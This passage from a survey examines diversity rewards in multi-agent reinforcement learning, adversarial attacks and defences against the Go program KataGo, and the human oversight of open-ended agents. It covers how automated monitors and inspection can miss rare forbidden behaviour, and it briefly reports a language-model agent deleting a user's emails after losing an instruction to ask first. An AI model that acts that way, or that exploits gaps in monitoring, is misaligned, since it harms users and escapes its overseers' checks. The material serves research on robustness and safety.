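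**difficulty score × (1 + 5 × rarity)**

Rarity is close to 1 for an unvisited group and about 0.37 for one with an average number of visits. The difficulty score is 1 when the solver's success rate, estimated from agreement among its answers, is 75 per cent, and 0 when that rate is below 50 or above 90 per cent. A question of ideal difficulty therefore receives a reward of about 2.8 in an average group and 6 in an unvisited one, while an impossible question receives 0 in either. When a novelty bonus is added to the reward instead, a high enough weight on the bonus can give a useless but unusual policy the highest total reward.

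The bonus can still outweigh difficulty within the accepted range. A question solved 55 per cent of the time has a difficulty score of 0.5, so in an unvisited group it earns 3, slightly more than a question of ideal difficulty in an average group. Prism scored 4.0 points higher than R-Zero on the AMC school competitions and 3.7 points higher on Minerva, a set of scientific problems. Prism also relies on the solver's agreement, so an ambiguous question could still pass.

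### Keeping the best of every type

Another way to preserve variety is to keep an archive of different solutions. MAP-Elites divides possible behaviour into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. A new solution competes only with the current holder of its cell, so a weak but unusual one can survive and later lead to something better. The method needs no bonus or weight λ, but the designer has to choose the features that define the cells.

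Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used an archive in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs run in shared memory and try to make one another crash. The researchers sorted programs into cells by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used. A language model, which did not itself learn, repeatedly edited a program drawn from the archive, and the result took over its cell if it did better than the program already there. The best program in each round became an opponent in later rounds.

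The researchers first ran one round against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3 per cent of them, at least one evolved program won or tied, but a single evolved program did so against only 27.9 per cent on average, so the individual programs were specialised.

They then did 96 separate runs of many rounds and tested the winners against 317 human programs. Winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of the human programs. When each new program played against as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 per cent. Replacing the archive with a single cell made the programs weaker, especially in later rounds.

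Yet the winners of separate runs became more alike in their results against the human programs, while their code stayed as varied as before. So an archive can keep the search varied even as the final players converge. The convergence was weak and appeared only across many runs. Some of it may come from the programs getting stronger, since programs that beat nearly every opponent have similar results however they win.

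The definition of a type matters a great deal. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) compared two definitions in three simple games, using small neural networks as players. Their algorithm alternates between improving the two sides. For one side, it finds varied players that do well against 50 fixed opponents, then selects 50 of those players as the other side's next opponents.

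The original version selects them by what their matches look like, using an image-recognition network. In the new version, every candidate plays all the previous opponents, and the program groups candidates that find the same opponents easy or hard. It then takes the strongest from each group, which should exclude most players that are different only because they lose. In one game, a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile mouse. These are the median results for the cat:

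| Measure | Selected by results | Selected by appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate of the best cat | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Highest position in a strength ranking (100% is top) | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| Worst result of the most reliable cat (above 0.5 is a win) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Share of the known types of challenge present | 58% | 48% |
| Result against the hardest mouse, using the best cat for it | 0.81 | 0.47 |
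| Fewest mice needed to beat every cat at least once | 2 | 1 |

No cat was safe against every mouse, but the set selected by results contained a winning reply to each mouse. With the same total number of matches, selecting by appearance did no better than selecting at random. Covering more types did not always produce stronger play. For the left-hand player in Pong, selecting by results covered fewer types (40 per cent, compared with 54) but won more often (59.8 per cent, compared with 53.8). The games were too simple to show how the method would cope with many strategies, because three opponents were usually enough to beat every player in a set.

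Researchers also use archives in red-teaming, where they search for many different weaknesses in a language model instead of repeatedly finding the same one.

When language models play board games themselves, training can make their moves less varied. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* counters this by training models on several good moves for the same position, with little loss of accuracy on familiar positions. But the models learned from fixed examples, so it is unclear whether the variety would survive self-play, where a model that wins with one of several equally good moves gets no extra reward for playing the others.

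## Predictability against unfamiliar opponents

Rewarding agents for unusual behaviour may make them harder for people to predict. An observer may want to predict what a particular agent will do next or, if a team has several agents, which of them will play. Someone who relies on an agent may instead want to predict whether it will still play well when an opponent does something new. Training for variety can affect these kinds of predictability differently.

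Researchers measure uncertainty in bits. A choice among n equally likely options has log₂(n) bits of uncertainty, so a coin flip has 1 bit. Suppose that a team has ten players, and each always opens with a move that none of the others uses. An observer who doesn't know which player is at the board faces log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the opening. An observer who knows the player faces none. The table compares this team with two alternatives:

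| | Bits, player unknown | Bits, player known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten players with one opening each | 3.3 | 0 |
| Ten players who each flip a coin between two openings of their own | 4.3 | 1 |
| One player who picks among ten openings at random | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A list of past openings would look the same for the ten specialists as for the single random player. But an observer can easily predict a specialist's play once its first move reveals which specialist is playing.

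The diverse AlphaZero team was much less varied than these imaginary specialists. At 400 simulations, its players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per opening position. If each player always repeats its choice, not knowing which player is moving adds an average of at most log₂(2.45), or about 1.3 bits, of uncertainty about the move. With 100,000 simulations, the limit is about 0.7 bits.

An agent's predictability is separate from how well it copes with new opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each throw with equal probability is as hard to predict as possible, and no opponent can beat it on average. The best evidence on unfamiliar opponents comes from Go, where a program far stronger than any human lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat.

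### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns and chooses its moves much as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move. Neither KataGo's developers nor the researchers who later trained defended versions used a diversity reward, so the Go results are evidence about self-play and ways to fix its weaknesses, and bear only indirectly on diversity rewards.

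Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Because it began with random play, it faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally ones that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent, but it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary's network judged these positions almost perfectly, so a neural network can evidently learn to assess them. KataGo probably hadn't learned to because they differed so much from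 its training games. AlphaZero had similar trouble with unfamiliar chess positions.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a second adversary. It builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding the group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

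The researchers also tested this cyclic attack on KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Extra search helped but did not fully solve the problem. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when the researchers gave it a billion.

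Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues note that the spinning-top hypothesis suggests there should be few cycles at KataGo's level, but the hypothesis concerns players of similar strength, and the players in this cycle are very unequal.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, and he beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, which it had not trained against.

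### When forecasts help the attacker

The attack worked partly because the adversary could predict KataGo's moves. During its search, the adversary runs KataGo's network to find KataGo's likely replies, whereas AlphaZero's search would assume that the opponent plays as AlphaZero does. An attacker needs to be able to run the network on any position but does not need to see its weights.

These forecasts are approximate because they leave out KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating the search, which takes far more compute. An earlier version of the adversary won all its test games when it could forecast KataGo exactly, and fewer when it couldn't. The researchers also examined five winning positions in which the later adversary had made a mistake that lost the game to KataGo with a million visits. With better forecasts, it found the right move in all five, but it had to simulate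 between 10 and 100,000 visits of KataGo's search, depending on the position.

Making an agent easier to predict can therefore make it easier to beat, if opponents have the same predictions. Predicting each move well is also not enough to tell whether the agent can be beaten, since KataGo's own network predicted the wrong result for most of the game.

Human players also learn KataGo's habits. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start after months of studying it, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when behind. Shin won the deciding game with solid territorial play, so his win is little evidence of how KataGo handles strange attacks. He doubted that he could beat KataGo consistently on the same terms.

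### Three defences, and new attacks on each

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting a Go program:

- **Practice from known positions.** KataGo's developers had begun starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
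- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore miss a large ring. The researchers trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were built for. KataGo stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary, and after nine rounds it beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But the researchers then trained new adversaries:

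| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, next in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
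| | Cyclic, next in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

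The figure for the transformer looks odd because the program had relatively little training, and most of the adversary's computation had gone into learning the original attack on KataGo. The researchers estimate that the transformer program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The weakness is evidently not limited to convolutional networks, since at 512 visits the transformer program lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

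Nine rounds of defence partly protected KataGo. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended version beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games.

Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. Against a cyclic attack, they capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. The new attacks mostly changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a person, but they were enough to defeat what KataGo had learned.

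Other results on network design are somewhat more encouraging. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent. The networks learned from human games instead of self-play. The test also used recorded attacks, so an adversary trained against the new network could do better, as happened with each of Tseng and colleagues' defences.

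In August 2026, the KataGo project announced on its training site that self-play was moving to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient. The announcement includes no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' findings suggest that transformers alone won't remove the weakness, but their program had far less training than KataGo.

### What varied opponents would have to cover

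People sometimes argue that training against diverse opponents makes an agent more dependable, because fewer strategies will be new to it. AlphaStar's progress against its validation agents supports this, though only for strategies humans already used.

An opponent that searches for weaknesses is a much harder test. The agent must have practised against every damaging strategy, or against one similar enough for the same defence to work. It must also meet these strategies often enough to learn the defence, and keep practising so that it doesn't forget. An agent that can handle 99 per cent of strategies may do well against ordinary opponents, but an attacker who discovers one of the others can use it in every game.

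KataGo's developer explains why this is so difficult in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the research on defences. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the safety of the inner group and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play explores ordinary fights between groups fairly well, but it rarely produces rings, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. Training an adversary probably turns up only one or two weaknesses, because those are already enough to win games.

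As a simplified example, suppose that rings differ in seven yes-or-no features, which gives 2⁷ = 128 kinds, and that an agent trains against sixteen opponents that each use a different kind. If the agent learns to handle only the kinds it practices against, it can handle 16 of the 128. If it also learns to handle the seven kinds that differ from each of those in just one feature, each opponent covers eight kinds. Sixteen opponents chosen so that these groups of eight don't overlap cover all 128, while sixteen random ones cover about two-thirds on average. A diversity reward might reduce the overlap, but that helps only if what the agent learns from one kind carries over to others.

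The Go defences had problems with both. Each adversary in the nine rounds started from the previous one, and all of them used rings, so the training opponents were not very diverse. What the defences learned against one kind of ring also carried over poorly to other kinds. Tseng and colleagues identify the same two problems. Their results show that a defence can fail against an attack that looks, to a human, almost the same as those it was trained on. They don't refute the case for a varied population, because Tseng and colleagues never tested one.

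A diversity measure based on behaviour may barely distinguish two similar-looking cyclic attacks, even if KataGo beats one and loses to the other. A measure based on results would distinguish them, but it could still reward useless ways of losing, as it did in other games.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover cyclic attacks and eliminate them through training, but they did not try it. Computation would be a serious obstacle, since in their nine rounds, finding attacks took eighteen times as much computation as learning to defend. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that population training brings diminishing returns as the population grows, and that a limited budget leaves the population full of undertrained policies.

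Results from the fighting game Street Fighter also suggest that competitive training helps but is not enough. The 2026 work *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* froze trained policies and trained a new agent to exploit each one. Nearly all the policies trained in two-player games were harder to exploit than a policy trained in single-player games, but the new agents and human players could still find weaknesses in them.

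Designers can also add opponents by hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong opponents, its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and others too cautious. This covers mistakes that the designers can think of. Designers would probably not have thought of the cyclic attacks on KataGo, because Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, even though enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years.

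Researchers can also use diversity to look for failures after training. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), keeps an archive of varied situations in which an agent does badly. It doesn't have to train a new adversary for each situation, which could greatly reduce the computation needed to find weaknesses.

### The case for removing known weaknesses

A varied population may not protect an agent from every new attack, but it can remove weaknesses that others have already found. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding one. That matters when most opponents copy published tricks or have no way to practise against the agent. Each defence also increased the computation needed for a successful attack, at least when the program searched enough.

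In small games, the benefit can extend to new adversaries. Lauffer and colleagues tested trained agents in a version of the coin-collecting game STORM in which agents cannot react to their partners. They trained new adversaries against each agent, using rational policy gradient to prevent self-sabotage. Agents that had already practised against such adversaries kept high scores. Every agent scored zero against an adversary without this constraint, because the adversary collected no coins. Practice could not have prevented this, since both players must collect coins to score.

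A wider population therefore protects the agent better against people repeating known attacks than against someone who can run the agent millions of times and train an opponent to beat it. *Beyond the Board* (2024) compares the latter case to the arms race in cybersecurity, where attackers respond to each defence by looking for a way around it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could also keep updating during use, so that an attacker would no longer have a fixed target.

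### Measuring whether agents are harder to forecast

The Go results show how well agents play against new opponents, but not whether a diversity reward makes their moves harder to predict. The experiments on the AlphaZero team come closer to testing this, but Zahavy and colleagues counted how many different moves the players chose instead of asking people or programs to predict them. Any-Play rewards recognisable styles, so a team trained with it might be varied and still easy to predict after a few moves.

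To test predictability directly, researchers could record games by agents trained with and without the reward, matched for strength, and train the same forecasting program on both sets. If the program gives a move a probability of p before the agent plays it, the program's loss on that move is −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The researchers could run the test once with the player's identity hidden from the program and once with it known. If the reward raised the loss only when the identity was hidden, the individual agents would be no harder to forecast than those trained without it. Repeating the test in games against unfamiliar opponents would show whether forecasts that are accurate in ordinary play stay accurate when an opponent does something new.

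## Human oversight of agents trained to behave unusually

Before people rely on an agent, they usually test it, decide what it must never do and keep a way to change or stop it. Rewarding agents for being different may make this oversight harder, since it produces more strategies to check and favours unfamiliar ones. It may also help, if varied agents expose one another's faults while they are still in simulation. The literature on the danger is mostly argument, and most of it concerns systems much more general than game-playing agents.

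### Creativity against control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, which keeps producing new designs or behaviours instead of working towards one fixed target. Novelty search is an example. The paper distinguishes the *ideal objective*, which is what the designer wants (including that nobody gets hurt), from the *explicit incentives*, which are what the program rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives.

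In ordinary training, designers reward something close to what they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, they have to guess which incentives will eventually lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. The more indirect the designer's influence, the harder it is to predict what the search will produce and whether it will be safe.

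A diversity bonus fits this description only partly, because the game reward still depends directly on winning and only the bonus is a guess about what will help. The argument is therefore stronger when λ is large.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim that control is hopeless. They note that breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, but that cane toads released in Australia did great damage without fixing the problem they were meant to solve. The paper reports no experiments and offers "few confident recommendations". It suggests some tests, such as running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random choices to see how far apart they end up. This test would also suit a population of game-playing agents.

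### Results that keep surprising an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer would find its results both novel and learnable. The results are novel if, whenever the observer stops studying them, there will always be later ones that are harder to predict. They are learnable if studying more of the earlier results makes the later ones easier to predict.

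Suppose an observer studies an agent's play in the first month of training and then predicts the moves of later versions. The observer's prediction loss is 1.2 bits per move on the second month's version and 2 bits on the sixth month's, so the play is becoming novel to this observer. If studying months two to five would have cut the loss on month six to 1.3 bits, the play is also learnable. A player that picks at random among ten openings isn't open-ended in this sense, because once the observer knows the odds, the loss on its choice of opening stays at 3.3 bits.

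Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned through self-play without a diversity reward. So training can surprise people without any such reward. Their definition applies to the sequence of policies that training produces, so it gives no reason to expect a single policy, released after training stops, to become more surprising over time. Novelty may also level off while training continues. Hughes and colleagues say this starts to happen after about a month for AdA, an agent that practises on 25 billion variants of simulated tasks.

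On supervision, they are concerned that people can guide a system only if they understand at least part of its output. They describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and want such systems to alert users to unexpected and possibly important results.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2025) applies the same definition to safety testing. An observer at time t estimates the expected harm from a result and accepts the result if the estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. The check fails over time if an early result passes and a later one exceeds ε, so passing one test doesn't show that every later version is safe. But novelty makes later results harder to predict, not necessarily more harmful, and the formula doesn't give a rate for such failures.

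Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They don't measure this. It may be true of a system that is already as good as it can be, but a poorly designed system could improve on all three. The incidents they describe involve language-model agents, such as one that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. They don't attribute any of these incidents to a diversity reward.

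Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that the strategies agents develop in response to one another "could be open-ended and thus fundamentally unpredictable". They cite Hughes and colleagues, along with theoretical work in which learning agents behave chaotically, although they know of no such chaos in the most advanced systems. Their own experiments do not test this claim. They more often recommend diversity, urging developers to test agents with varied partners and opponents and to avoid building many agents on the same model, since such agents could all fail in the same way.

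None of these four works measures whether people are worse at supervising agents trained with a diversity reward than agents trained without one. The concern is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

### Varied training, one released policy

The first reply to the concern is that the agent people use need not be as varied as the agents it trained with. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on TrajeDi, which trains several cooperative agents with a reward for differing from one another, and one more agent to work well with all of them. Only this last agent is the final product. AlphaStar's Zerg agent likewise seems to have used few strategies against people after training in a varied league.

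A single policy may still be hard to predict, because an agent that works well with many partners has to adapt to them and may behave differently with each one. The supervisor does, however, have only one policy to test.

The other reply is that variety exposes failures before release. AlphaStar's exploiters were trained for this purpose. MADRID applies the idea to situations instead of opponents, archiving those in which an agent does badly. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, agents in multi-agent systems tend to overfit to their training settings, and MADRID's developers tested it on trained teams in simulated eleven-a-side football. The original MADRID paper, *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), uses MAP-Elites to keep the archive varied.

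These methods find failures that the game's score can detect, such as a loss to an exploiter, which the program records without anyone watching. But if the main agent wins by doing something its designers would forbid, the program records a success. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make systems more robust, but argue that the systems still need a separate safety analysis because they can fail in new ways outside the conditions tested.

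### Choosing what to release

One precaution, drawn from the chess team, is to release player 0, which learned only to win. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar division outside competitive games. Several "follower" policies explore around a leader and receive a bonus for being easy to tell apart, which keeps them from bunching together. The leader learns from what they find but never receives the bonus.

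A released policy that isn't rewarded for unusual behaviour may still behave unacceptably. KataGo's weakness and the hide-and-seek agents' exploit both arose without a diversity reward. In the chess team, all ten players are in one network, so anyone who can change the input that selects player 0 can switch to any of the other nine.

Selecting a player by its number lets a supervisor test a particular player, such as player 3, and then make sure that the system uses it. However, the number doesn't describe how the player plays. Someone has to find that out by watching games, and the description may not hold in unfamiliar positions. If a rule picks a different player for each opening, as in Zahavy and colleagues' matches, the supervisor has to check every player the rule might pick.

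The setting may also have no effect. The behaviour of Tang and colleagues' single network changed little with the reward weights it received. Systems that combine several policies by vote have no single player to select. Voting can filter out a strange action that only one policy favours, but it may also switch between the policies' plans and produce a sequence of actions that none of them would have played.

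A supervisor might instead remove the side reward when the agent goes into use. For most agents this changes nothing, because rewards affect a policy only while it is learning. The chess agents also used the side reward in their search, so removing it did change their play. But their network's move probabilities still reflected what it had learned with that reward. To weaken those habits, designers could train the agent further on the game reward alone, as Tang and colleagues did in their final stage. This should remove habits that lose games, but it gives the agent no reason to drop habits that don't affect the result, even ones the designers dislike.

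### Limits on distance

The chess team's cap on distance discourages large differences between players but doesn't forbid them. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces DiCo, a method that directly controls the distance between agents in a team. Each agent's policy combines a part shared by the whole team and the agent's own deviation from it. DiCo measures the team's diversity and rescales the deviations to reach a value the designer chooses. If the measured diversity is 0.5 and the designer wants 0.2, DiCo multiplies the deviations by 0.4. In a later version, from *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), the designer can set a range, and the method rescales the policies only when the team's diversity is outside it.

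The DiCo paper names the main difficulty, which is that choosing the right diversity value takes some knowledge of the task. A more basic problem for supervision is that distance from teammates doesn't measure distance from acceptable behaviour. If ten agents all do the same forbidden thing, their diversity is zero, so they satisfy any upper limit on diversity. Measures based on averages also barely register rare behaviour. If an agent starts doing something in 1 per cent of its games, the share of games containing it rises by only one percentage point.

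A penalty for departing from human play, like AlphaStar's, at least compares agents with something outside the team. But it depends on a network trained to imitate people, so it can be weakest in situations where human games offer the least guidance. If an agent always takes one action in a situation, and the network gives that action a probability of q, the Kullback–Leibler penalty there is −ln(q). In a familiar situation, the network might give a reckless action a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the penalty would be about 9.2. In a situation no human player has faced, the network might spread its probability evenly over ten actions, so the penalty for any of them would be only about 2.3.

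Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue on theoretical grounds that a penalty for departing from a reference policy cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the reference is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they say today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure they describe.

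The penalty can also become so strong that it stops an agent from learning at all, if the reference policy varies its actions too little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested reference policies whose average action earned 60 per cent of the best possible score, and varied how much they spread their actions around that average. As the spread approached zero, the penalty grew very large and training became unstable.

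### Inspecting strategies one by one

The most direct way to supervise an agent is to watch it play, but this works less well for rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in a share p of games, and the games are independent, the chance that it appears in none of the n games watched is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of games, the chance of missing it in 100 games is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

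| Share of games with the behaviour | Chance of missing it in 100 games | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the observer recognises the behaviour on sight and that the behaviour is as common in testing as in use. An opponent who knows how to provoke the behaviour can make it more common in use. For example, years of ordinary play had not exposed KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack.

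Inspecting games is more useful when the inspector knows which player played each one. Suppose one of ten players does something forbidden in 10 per cent of its games and the others never do it. If the system picks players at random, the behaviour appears in 1 per cent of all games, and an inspector needs 299 random games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Testing each player for 29 games takes 290 games in total and gives about the same chance. Testing them separately also makes it easy to see which player is responsible and leave it out.

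*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing is a very inefficient way to find rare, catastrophic failures and can create "a false sense of safety". It recommends searching for situations in which the agent is likely to fail. If the agent fails in 20 per cent of games played from those situations, 14 games are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

A large league is much harder to inspect, because an agent may behave differently against each opponent. A league of 900 stored players has 900 × 899 / 2 = 404,550 pairings. If a game takes ten minutes to watch, seeing one game from each pairing would take 67,425 hours, or almost eight years without a break. At 299 games per pairing, the total is about 121 million games, which a program could play and score but people could never watch in full.

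Inspecting the league takes far less work if reviewers first choose which agent to release. A single agent has 899 pairings with the others, and watching one game from each would take about 150 hours. That is feasible, but it would miss most rare behaviour, and the league may not contain the opponents that matter.

Sheth and colleagues suggest that cheap automatic monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors. If a monitor flagged one game in a thousand from the 121 million, people would still have about 121,000 to review. A monitor trained on known problems may also miss new ones, and a diversity reward favours behaviour that differs from what came before. Ecoffet and colleagues propose using a model of human preferences to guide the search itself, because asking people directly can be too expensive.

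### When the forbidden behaviour is also new

A novelty reward reinforces any behaviour that its measure counts as new, so the agent cannot learn from it which behaviour the designer would forbid. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) gives the example of an imaginary kitchen robot that learns as many skills as it can with a knife, where hurting someone would count as a new skill.

A milder version of this problem occurs in simulated robots. Yang, Moerland and Preuss (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, report that a simulated cheetah trained only for diverse skills did well on that measure by learning to roll in every direction, although people would rather have it run without flipping over.

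Subtracting a penalty for forbidden behaviour may not prevent it, because the novelty bonus can be larger than the penalty. If the behaviour earns a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 3, the agent still gains 2. A penalty of 6 would work only until the agent found a more unusual version with a bonus of 7. The designer needs a way to state the limit so that no amount of extra novelty can outweigh it.

Rewards can also interact. *Motif* (2023) trained an agent for a dungeon game with an auxiliary reward based on a language model's preferences. On its own, this reward led to fairly human-like behaviour. In one task, however, combining it with the game's reward produced behaviour that no longer matched human intuition. The paper calls this "misalignment by composition". Designers therefore need to test the rewards together as well as separately.

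### Diversity under safety constraints

Some methods multiply the diversity reward by a score for how acceptable the behaviour is. If the score for rolling is zero, new ways of rolling earn nothing. Yang and colleagues used foundation models (large, general-purpose models) to score what the agent does and re-weighted its reward by those scores. A simulated cheetah trained this way learned skills without rolling or flipping, and avoided hazardous areas. However, a forbidden behaviour can still earn the full bonus if the foundation model scores it highly.

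*COLLIE* (2026) guides the agent with a small amount of feedback on which behaviour is good or bad. Its simulated robots learned varied movements within the safe areas, while robots trained without such guidance often entered hazardous ones. The method also worked when the limit was on movement instead of location, in a test where a simulated cheetah had to avoid flipping over.

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a coefficient to set how human preferences affect the reward. Making it negative by mistake can lead the agent to discover skills contrary to human values, so the paper recommends always keeping it positive.

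A stricter approach is to maximise diversity subject to a constraint. *Trajectory First* (2025) requires a minimum task score, as did the earlier work on walking figures. This excludes useless behaviour but allows harmful behaviour that scores well.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) adds a separate safety limit for real robots, which can damage themselves by falling. A network estimates each skill's future safety cost, and training requires that cost to be no higher than zero for every skill. If the limit applied only to the average over 100 skills, 99 safe ones could offset one in which the robot always fell. But the network's estimates can be wrong, and the designer still has to list the costs.

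Measures of success can allow the same kind of trade. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) scores agents by *safe state coverage*, which adds 1 for each state covered in a safe area and subtracts 1 for each in a hazardous one. An agent that covers 100 safe states and 20 hazardous ones scores 80, the same as one that covers 80 safe states and never enters a hazard. Reporting the two counts separately would show the difference. In the same tests, agents trained with two other diversity methods stayed in the safe area but hardly moved, so their behavior varied little.

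Most of this work trains one agent at a time, but *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) combines safety constraints with a reward for varied exploration in teams. It argues that, without effective exploration, constrained agents tend to become safe at the expense of the task. It tests this approach in six cooperative settings. The approach rewards randomness, which does not necessarily produce distinct strategies.

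Competitive training makes constraints harder to add. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacking model against a defending one. Extra rewards would stop the game from being zero-sum, so the paper treats them in theory as limits on which policies the players may use. Its safety guarantee then still holds at equilibrium, but according to the paper, no one can enforce such limits exactly on a neural network. In practice it uses penalties, so an agent may still break a limit when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

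In a league, designers would also have to decide which agents the limits apply to. An exploiter that breaks the rules in a simulation harms nobody, and the main agent may need to practise against it, since real opponents may not follow those rules. The designers could restrict only the agents they might release. That would be difficult when the players share one network, as the chess team's do, because releasing one player would mean releasing the rule-breakers too.
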